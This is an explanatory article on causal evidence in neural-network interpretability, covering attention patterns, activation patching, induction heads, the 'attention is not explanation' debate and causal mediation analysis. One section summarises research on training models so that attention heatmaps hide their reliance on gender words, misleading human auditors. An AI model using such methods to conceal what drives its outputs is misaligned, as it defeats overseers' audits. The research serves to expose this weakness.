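# Causal evidence for explanations of neural networks: attention patterns, circuits and interventions

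## What a transformer computes and what an explanation of it claims

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down how the finished network gets from a prompt to an answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the network's internal values and weights as well as its inputs and outputs.

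Researchers gather evidence about those internals in two broad ways. They can observe the network, either by recording which earlier words a given part draws on or by training a small classifier to extract some piece of information from the internal values. They can also change one of those values while the network runs and measure how the output changes. Researchers have long disputed how much either kind of evidence establishes about the cause of an output, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the parts of the network do.

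### The parts of a transformer

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then keeps a running vector for each token position, and researchers call these vectors the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the vector at any position is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added there.

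This additivity is why people can speak of one component's contribution at all, since each contribution is a term in a sum. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates the sum a little. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input most of it folds into the neighbouring weights.)

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. The MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to map it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix to map the result back down. Barez and colleagues associate MLP layers with transforming features and retrieving facts, and heads with routing. Attention heads are much better understood than MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models of at most two layers, leaving MLP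 layers out of most of their analysis, and called the omission a major weakness.

A final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each layer. Newer models keep the same overall design but change some components. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many MLP blocks.

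### Where a head looks and what it copies

At each position, a head does the following. It computes a query vector from the residual stream at that position, and a key vector from the stream there and at every earlier position. The match between the query and each key, rescaled so that the results sum to one, gives a set of weights: the attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector at each position, mixes the values according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream after one more multiplication. In symbols, with x_j for the stream at position j and A_ij for the weight that position i puts on position j:

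output at i = Σ_j A_ij · (W_O W_V) x_j

The weights A depend only on the query and key matrices, which together form the QK circuit. That is where the head looks. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, and it fixes what the head copies from a position once it looks there. ("Circuit" in these two names means a pair of matrices. Elsewhere the word means a subgraph of components that researchers claim carries out some behaviour.)

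Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the two halves are separable. They imagine running the model once, storing every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens. The separation also causes an error that they frequently saw in their one-layer models. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its output depends only on the word it attends to, "keep".

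An attention pattern therefore shows only part of what a head does. For example, a head may put nearly all its attention weight on a word and then add something to the residual stream that makes the model less likely to predict that word.

### One prompt and one measure

GPT-2 small has such heads. The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a family of prompts on this pattern and traced a circuit of 26 attention heads that the model uses to complete them.

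Their main measure is the logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of zero means the model gives the two names equal probability. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to other words. The logit difference ignores those words, so it measures the model's preference between the two names and not how likely a name is to come next.

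Wang and colleagues found three heads in the last layers that increase this difference. At the final position, these Name Mover Heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Two other heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, attend to names in the same way but reduce the difference. Someone who saw only the attention patterns would put all five heads in one class. The two types differ in their OV circuits. When Wang and colleagues passed names through that circuit alone, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for the Name Mover Heads, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, the figure was 98% once they flipped the sign of the circuit.

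### Ablation and activation patching

To learn what a head contributes, researchers intervene on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This can disrupt later layers that may rely on the component's usual average output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts used the same sentence templates but with three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a head was outputting a name but removed the information about which name. Researchers can also ablate a component by replacing its output with its value on another input.

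Choose that other input with care and the result is activation patching. It takes a pair of prompts and three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make the second prompt by changing the repeated name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". With round numbers invented for the purpose:

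1. The clean run uses the original prompt. The experimenter stores the internal values, and the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.
2. The corrupted run uses the altered prompt. The same logit difference is −3.
3. The patched run uses the altered prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one head's output with the value stored from the clean run and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. The logit difference comes out at 1.5.

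The share of the effect that the patch restores is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), which here is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 4.5 / 6, or 75%. The share is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean result. A component that works against the right answer can give a negative share.

This head's stored output already carries the effect of every earlier component that fed into it on the clean run, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching a late head can therefore restore the results of computation done much earlier in the network, so the result does not show that this head does three quarters of the computation. The shares for different heads also need not add up to 100%.

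Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the original values were necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. For example, if the correct answer depends on both heads A and B, restoring only A does not recover the answer, but corrupting only A is enough to lose it.

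Above all, a patch can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. A head whose whole contribution is to make some name likely behaves the same way on both prompts above, and patching it has no effect, however important it is. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt prompts of this type, each of which traces something else. Fitted to the running prompt, they include:

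| Corrupted prompt | What patching can then trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Which name is the indirect object, its position being the same |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Where the model holds the names themselves |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | Whether a name occurs twice at all |

### Three levels of causal question

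Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped found the modern theory of causal inference, sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level is not enough to answer questions at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability as part of a wider argument for stating claims in causal terms. Its example is refusal, in which a model declines to answer a harmful request.

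*Association.* A researcher can collect prompts, label each by whether the model refused or complied, and record the activations at some layer. If the probability of refusal given those activations differs from the overall probability, an outside classifier can decode refusal from the layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as whether the prompt contains violent words, that affects both the activations and the refusals.

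In an *intervention*, researchers set the activations at that layer to a chosen value, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the refusal rate with the baseline. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test. That rules out a common cause as the explanation. It doesn't show whether this is the refusal mechanism or one of several, or whether the effect would hold up against a new jailbreak, a prompt built to get round refusals. Barez and colleagues similarly note that other causally important structures may exist alongside the known direction in the residual stream that steers models towards or away from refusal. The 75% in the patching example is interventional evidence.

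One *counterfactual* question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse on a particular run where a jailbreak succeeded. The answer holds only for that forward pass. Pearl's method infers the background factors that produced the observed run, makes the change, and computes the new outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, because nobody has supplied the structural model that the other two need. Such a model specifies how the variables depend on each other and which of them stay fixed.

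The last two levels are harder to tell apart for a network than for a patient in a drug trial. Nobody can give the patient the other treatment on the same day, but an experimenter can rerun the same prompt through the same weights with one value changed, and it is not obvious what background factor remains to infer. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. They also reserve the word "necessary" for counterfactual claims about a particular input, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use it for any patch that breaks the behaviour, so two papers can report the same measurements but differ on whether a component was necessary.

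### Present, important, or performing a function

Much confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that the network contains certain information, that a component affects the output, and that a component performs a named function.

Presence is the easiest to show. A simple classifier can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, with more than 97% accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues recount two results that show why such a score does not prove that the model uses the information. First, classifiers of similar capacity also score well on random labels with no linguistic content, so some of their success is memorisation. Second, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. They found no correlation between how accurately a classifier could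 read a property and how much the model depended on it.

Showing that a component matters requires an intervention, and even a large effect may not show what the component does. Zhang and Nanda remark that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. Finding that it matters for the Mary and John prompt therefore reveals little about how the model picks a name. The absence of an effect can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could no longer do it when they removed all the later MLP layers together.

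A claim about function describes what a component does, so it has consequences beyond the experiment that suggested it. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that Name Mover Heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and they tested the copying separately. Over 500 samples, a head's attention weight on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much the head wrote in that name's direction. The test of the OV circuit alone showed that the copying extended to names in general. They established just as firmly that the Negative Name Mover Heads write against the names they attend to. They speculate that a model contains these heads because they let it hedge, and so avoid heavy losses in training when it is wrong.

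### Faithful and plausible explanations

Readers can find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

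Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

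An obvious account of how to complete the running prompt is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Anyone could write this without examining the network, so its plausibility is not evidence of how GPT-2 small completes the prompt. A faithful account also has to cover the 0.7% of prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against scoring explanations against the correct answers because this rewards an account of what the model should have done.

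Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given task or range of inputs. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does, and anyone who demands strict faithfulness can always find a counterexample. Circuit researchers mostly follow this approach. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and report how much of the behaviour remains.

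## Attention patterns as explanations

Reading an attention pattern takes a single run of the model, whereas testing a circuit by ablation takes many. For years, researchers commonly presented the pattern itself as the explanation, saying, for example, that a model called a film review negative because it attended to the word "waste". Experiments from 2019 onwards showed that this inference often fails, though they did not rule out every use of attention patterns.

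### The case for reading attention

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. If GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" at the end of the running example prompt, some head must have moved information about Mary from an earlier position, and the attention weights show which positions each head drew on.

The attention weights are also part of the computation, because the network multiplies by them to produce its output. Reading them doesn't require fitting a second, simpler model to the network's behaviour, as many explanation methods do, and such a model may be wrong. Reading attention patterns also takes little compute, even in large models, whereas ablating the heads one at a time takes a separate run for each.

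Reading attention patterns has led to discoveries. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 heads of BERT's base version, which can attend to both earlier and later words. They used each head as a grammar classifier, without further training, by taking the other word that a given word attended to most as the head's prediction. They scored these predictions on *Wall Street Journal* text annotated with grammatical relations and compared them with the best fixed rule for each relation, such as "always pick the next word".

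| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifier to its noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

BERT was trained without grammatical labels. Another attention head linked a phrase to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time. A rule that matched the main words of the two phrases was correct 52% of the time, and a hand-written system of several rules was correct 69% of the time.

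The fixed rules are an important control because English tends to put related words side by side, which makes it hard to tell a head that tracks grammatical relations from one that attends to the neighbouring word. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) describes a search for heads that link verbs to subjects and nouns to pronouns, but the candidates mostly attended to the neighbouring word. Such behaviour can account for the score of the noun-modifier head in the table, which beats its fixed rule by 0.2 points, but not that of the direct-object head, which beats its rule by almost 47. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, also records that studies with different datasets and methods agree that some heads attend to objects more than a positional rule would predict.

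These scores show that some heads' attention matches grammatical relations between words. They don't show what information the direct-object head copies from the verb, or whether any later computation depends on that information.

### Induction heads

The best-known discovery of this kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer copies information about each word into the next position, so the position of "sat" contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "sat", which makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next. Together, the two heads can continue a repeated sequence of any words.

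*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must show *prefix matching*, attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. It must also show *copying*, where its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The attention pattern can only establish prefix matching, so copying needs a separate test. Because the tokens are random, the model can't have learned from its training text that they belong together.

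Olsson and colleagues then made a much larger claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant that models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the loss (the model's prediction error) on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads, and they set it out as six arguments:

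1. Early in training, models with more than one layer go through a short phase in which induction heads form and in-context learning improves sharply.
2. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the improvement moved with them.
3. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning.
4. Heads that met the narrow copying definition also appeared to do more abstract kinds of pattern completion.
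5. In small models, the researchers could explain from the weights how the heads work, and the mechanism looks easy to adapt to looser matches.
6. Many of the measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, which suggests that the mechanism is the same.

Only the third argument intervenes on the heads themselves. The second intervenes on the architecture, which could alter other things that form at the same time. The paper is unusually open about the difference, and grades its best evidence for each version of the claim:

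| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, Olsson and colleagues call the overall case circumstantial and warn that the correlations could be confounded, because some other structure might form in the same phase of training and account for most of the effect. They grade the evidence for the broad claim as weakest in the models that people use, even though heads with the defining pattern appear there too.

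### Changing the weights

The first direct tests of attention as an explanation used recurrent classifiers, an older type of network. In these networks, an encoder reads the text word by word and produces a vector for each word. In the common BiLSTM version, the encoder reads in both directions, so each vector can already contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then weights the vectors and adds them up, and a final layer classifies the sum. Researchers displayed the weights as a heatmap over the words.

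In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if a heatmap of attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The researchers ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no correspondence and 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Attention agreed similarly weakly with a ranking based on how much the output changed when each word was left out, with a tau of about 0.30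 on IMDB. But when the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to at least 0.65 on every classification dataset.

Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for the most different weights that would change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". With alternative weights concentrated on "was", the model's score for a positive review was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the same review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. However, in a task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, changing the weights substantially changed the prediction when the model had detected diabetes, probably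 because a few words carried nearly all the evidence.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth for importance, and that many irrelevant words could lower Kendall's tau. They doubted that this noise explained all of the disagreement, because the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the classifier's decision, ignoring how those vectors relate to the original words. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the most attended vector usually had more effect than removing a random one, but the decision stayed the same in the great majority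 of cases.

They then removed items from the top of the ranking downwards until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. Ranking by attention often beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight did better. In 10 of their 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In models that attended over hundreds of words, flipping the decision often required removing a large fraction of them, including many with tiny weights.

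The encoder mattered here too. Decisions flipped sooner when it mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. With no encoder, attention also ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Both papers' results therefore suggest that mixing before the attention layer matters, because the weight on the position of "waste" applies to a vector that may also contain information from the rest of the review.

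### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and chosen new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights produce the same prediction, since an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, unless attention was supposed to give the only explanation.

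Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They forced the model to weight every position equally and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset. Shuffling weights that barely improve the score can't show much about attention, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes data, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. It varied a great deal for one class of the diabetes data, so the earlier altered weights seemed less remarkable.

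Their harder test was to train an entire second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently. For each text, they minimised

distance between the two predictions − λ · divergence between the two attention patterns

where λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. One set of parameters now had to produce the alternative weights for every text. Such models turned out to exist. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easy.

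Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights to guide a much simpler classifier that sees each word without its context. On IMDB reviews, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. On short film-review sentences, the scores were 0.824 with the original weights, 0.812 with equal weights and 0.592 with adversarial weights. They took these results as evidence that ordinary attention has learned something meaningful about which words matter. On a task of classifying anaemia, however, the adversarial weights were as good as the originals.

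It does show that ordinary training tends to put weight on words that are informative about the label, but not whether the original model relied on those words. At the setting where its attention weights scored 0.700 as a guide, the adversarial IMDB model itself scored 0.905, so a network can classify reviews well with attention weights that are poor guides to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about judging explanations by the correct answers applies here, because the simple classifier tests the weights against the labels and so favours heatmaps that would make sense for a good model.

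Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. They saw no reason to give up attention as a source of plausible explanations, but thought their adversarial models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

A model's developer can also arrange for the heatmap to mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

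penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. It does not stop the model from using these words.

The clearest case is the task of identifying a person's gender from a biography. The researchers labelled the biographies by their pronouns, so a model that really ignored the pronouns would do badly.

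| Model | Attention on pronouns, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy with pronouns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors with no encoder | 99.2% → 0.8% | 100% → 99.2% | 66.8% |
| BiLSTM | 96.8% → under 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| BERT, most attentive head | 99.7% → under 0.0001% | 100% → 99.8% | 72.8% |

The method worked less well on a sentiment task. Removing the attention greatly reduced the two smaller models' accuracy, though BERT kept nearly all of its accuracy.

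Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students attention heatmaps from BiLSTM models that used gender to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced none, yet they rated the heatmaps' trustworthiness at 2.67 out of 4, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Three people is a tiny sample, but low attention on gender words clearly gives an auditor no evidence that a model ignores gender if the developer had a reason to hide its use.

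The failure rates reported by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are not estimates for transformer language models. All three papers studied classifiers with an encoder and at most two attention layers, and Serrano and Smith expressly left multi-head attention and self-attention untested. In a BiLSTM, information can also pass between words through the recurrent connections as well as through attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero in their manipulated BiLSTM, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the encoder had already passed the pronouns' information to neighbouring positions.

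A transformer has no recurrent connections, but each attention layer mixes information across positions. By a late layer, the vector at "waste" may hold information from many earlier words, so the objection about mixing still applies. The BERT results apply more directly, because BERT is a transformer. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between pronouns and other words in every layer, so that only a special classification token could attend to both. BERT still learned to classify with almost perfect accuracy while placing almost no visible attention on the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues didn't trace how BERT did this. In the model with no encoder, they found that the vectors for the pronouns grew much longer during training, which made up for their tiny attention weights, and any attention head could compensate in the same way.

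### Weight and contribution

A small example shows why long vectors can make up for small weights. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1. If the head copied the first token at full weight, it would add 0.1 to the logit of the right answer, and for the second token it would add 5. The actual contributions are:

- first token: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- second token: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The token with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much. A heatmap shows only the first factor in each product, the attention weight, which comes from the head's QK circuit. The second factor depends on the OV circuit and on the vector at that position.

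The example also suggests why gradients did better in Serrano and Smith's tests. The gradient of this logit with respect to each weight is the second factor, 0.1 or 5. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives back 0.09 and 0.5. Serrano and Smith also ranked weights by this product, which often flipped decisions slightly sooner than ranking by the gradient alone.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes a correction along these lines. Instead of the weight α on a token, it measures ‖α f(x)‖, the length of the token's weighted vector, where f(x) is the token's vector after the head has transformed it. This identifies which tokens supply most of what the head writes, but this length doesn't reflect the vector's direction. In GPT-2 small, the Name Mover Heads and Negative Name Mover Heads can both write long vectors for a name, yet they push its logit in opposite directions. A long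 vector may also point in a direction that no later component uses.

The opposite mismatch, a large weight with little effect, is also common. The weights in an attention pattern must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere, even at a word where its function doesn't apply. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. The separator occurred twice in segments of up to 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given each occurrence less than 1%. Researchers now call tokens that absorb attention in this way attention sinks.

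Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator works as a "no-op", a way for the head to do nothing. They doubted that the separator instead gathers information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because heads at the separator's own position gave more than 90% of their attention to separators and so gathered very little. The direct-object head fits the no-op explanation, since objects attend to their verbs and words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also measured how strongly BERT's loss responded to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing that attention had very little effect on the loss.

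*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* examined attention from the classification token, which BERT uses to make its prediction, in the final layer. The separator token received the most attention on most of the tasks, and punctuation did on the others. Anyone who read these weights as measures of importance would be badly misled.

### Patterns as hypotheses

Most researchers now give attention patterns a more modest role. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this shift and recommend using patterns to suggest what a head might do, then ablating the head to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The pattern alone is not enough because heads with similar patterns can have opposite effects, as the two kinds of Name Mover Head do. Ablation has its own errors, which depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the head's output.

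Researchers can also intervene on the attention pattern itself. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size and copies saved throughout training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, or the names task of Wang and colleagues, the probability a model assigned to the right answer often stayed near zero and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

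Baherwani and colleagues ran a prompt through the copy of the model from just after the jump and stored each head's attention pattern. They then ran the same prompt through the copy from just before the jump, forcing one head at a time to use its stored pattern and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. No single head accounted for the jump, but patching in the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once recovered most of the missing performance. Some of these heads had changed from attending roughly evenly to attending to the previous token or to the token to be copied.

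The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some of the recovery reflects that selection. Most of the analysis also uses a single prompt for each task. But the experiment shows that better attention patterns can be enough to bring out an ability in a model whose other weights have not changed. An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues supports this point for models in training. They gave small transformers a synthetic task in which each output depended on three of 16 input bits. The models normally learned the task in sudden jumps, but they learned it smoothly and almost at once when the researchers biased attention towards the relevant bits.

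This looks like the reverse of Jain and Wallace's result, since in both cases the researchers replaced the attention weights and let the rest of the model run. The tasks and architectures probably account for much of the difference. A film review contains many words that reveal its verdict, and a BiLSTM spreads their information over many positions, so many different attention weights can produce much the same prediction. A transformer continuing a repeated sequence has to retrieve a particular token, and it can do so only through attention. Changing an attention pattern is therefore less likely to change the output when the model can get the same information elsewhere.

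Attention patterns are also currently used to label heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) scored heads for two behaviours, attending to the previous token and induction, and then used the heads' weights to measure how far the directions that one head writes to overlap with those that a later head reads from. In a two-layer attention-only model, the overlap was large only between the top two previous-token heads and the top induction head, measured with the weights that the induction head uses to compute its keys. The account of induction requires this connection, and comparing weights reveals it without running any particular prompt. An intervention is still needed to show that a given behaviour depends on the connection.

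Two other studies show that attention averaged over heads can be a poor measure of what influences behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word inside the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five versions of a passage inserted into a model's context, on 36 matched cases. The version that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only version that had an effect received less. The average could still hide one head whose pattern differs between success and failure.

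### What a pattern can establish alone

Attention patterns alone can support some conclusions. A pattern records which positions a head attended to on a given prompt, so a researcher can learn what controls the head's attention by choosing prompts carefully. For example, the test for induction heads uses random tokens. If a head consistently attends to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, whatever the tokens are, it is responding to the repetition and not to familiar word pairs. Changing the input is an intervention, so this is causal evidence about the head's attention, though not about its effect on the output. Explaining which information in the query and key vectors produced the match requires other methods.

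If an attention weight is exactly zero, the head copies nothing from that position. The model may still use the information from there, because an earlier layer may have moved it to another position or another head may read it from the original one. If the weight is small but not zero, ruling out a contribution requires checking the length of the transformed vector, since a long vector can offset a small weight.

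Patterns can also show what information a network's attention contains. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's grammatical parent from BERT's attention weights and standard word vectors. It was right for 77% of words, substantially better than the same classifier using attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, so much of the grammatical information came from what BERT had learned in training. But the score does not show that BERT uses this information to predict words, and the same is true for the parts of speech that other classifiers read from BERT's activations.

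## Circuits tested by intervening on components and connections

Observation alone can't show what a network uses, so many researchers hold that a claim about a mechanism must pass experiments that change the mechanism. Circuits suit such experiments well because they lead to testable predictions. If certain heads and connections produce a behaviour, it should persist when researchers ablate everything else, and it should change when one of those connections carries the wrong information. Researchers can test both predictions on the model itself with as many prompts as they like.

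### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They introduced the method with an example from Pearl, in which a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator. The drug has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin and a direct effect by every other route.

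In a network, the prompt takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head can be the mediator. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their measure, y, was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which for this prompt was 3.1% / 22.4%, or 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 31.5% / 2.4%, or 13.1. They defined three effects, each as a proportional change from the original ratio:

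- total effect = y(man prompt) / y(nurse prompt) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6
- natural direct effect = y(man prompt, mediator kept at its "nurse" value) / y(nurse prompt) − 1
- natural indirect effect = y(nurse prompt, mediator set to its "man" value) / y(nurse prompt) − 1

Activation patching measures the indirect effect, since it keeps the prompt the same and gives one component the value it has on another prompt. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because a component may matter only when something else changes along with it. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the two nearly did add up to the total for gender bias.

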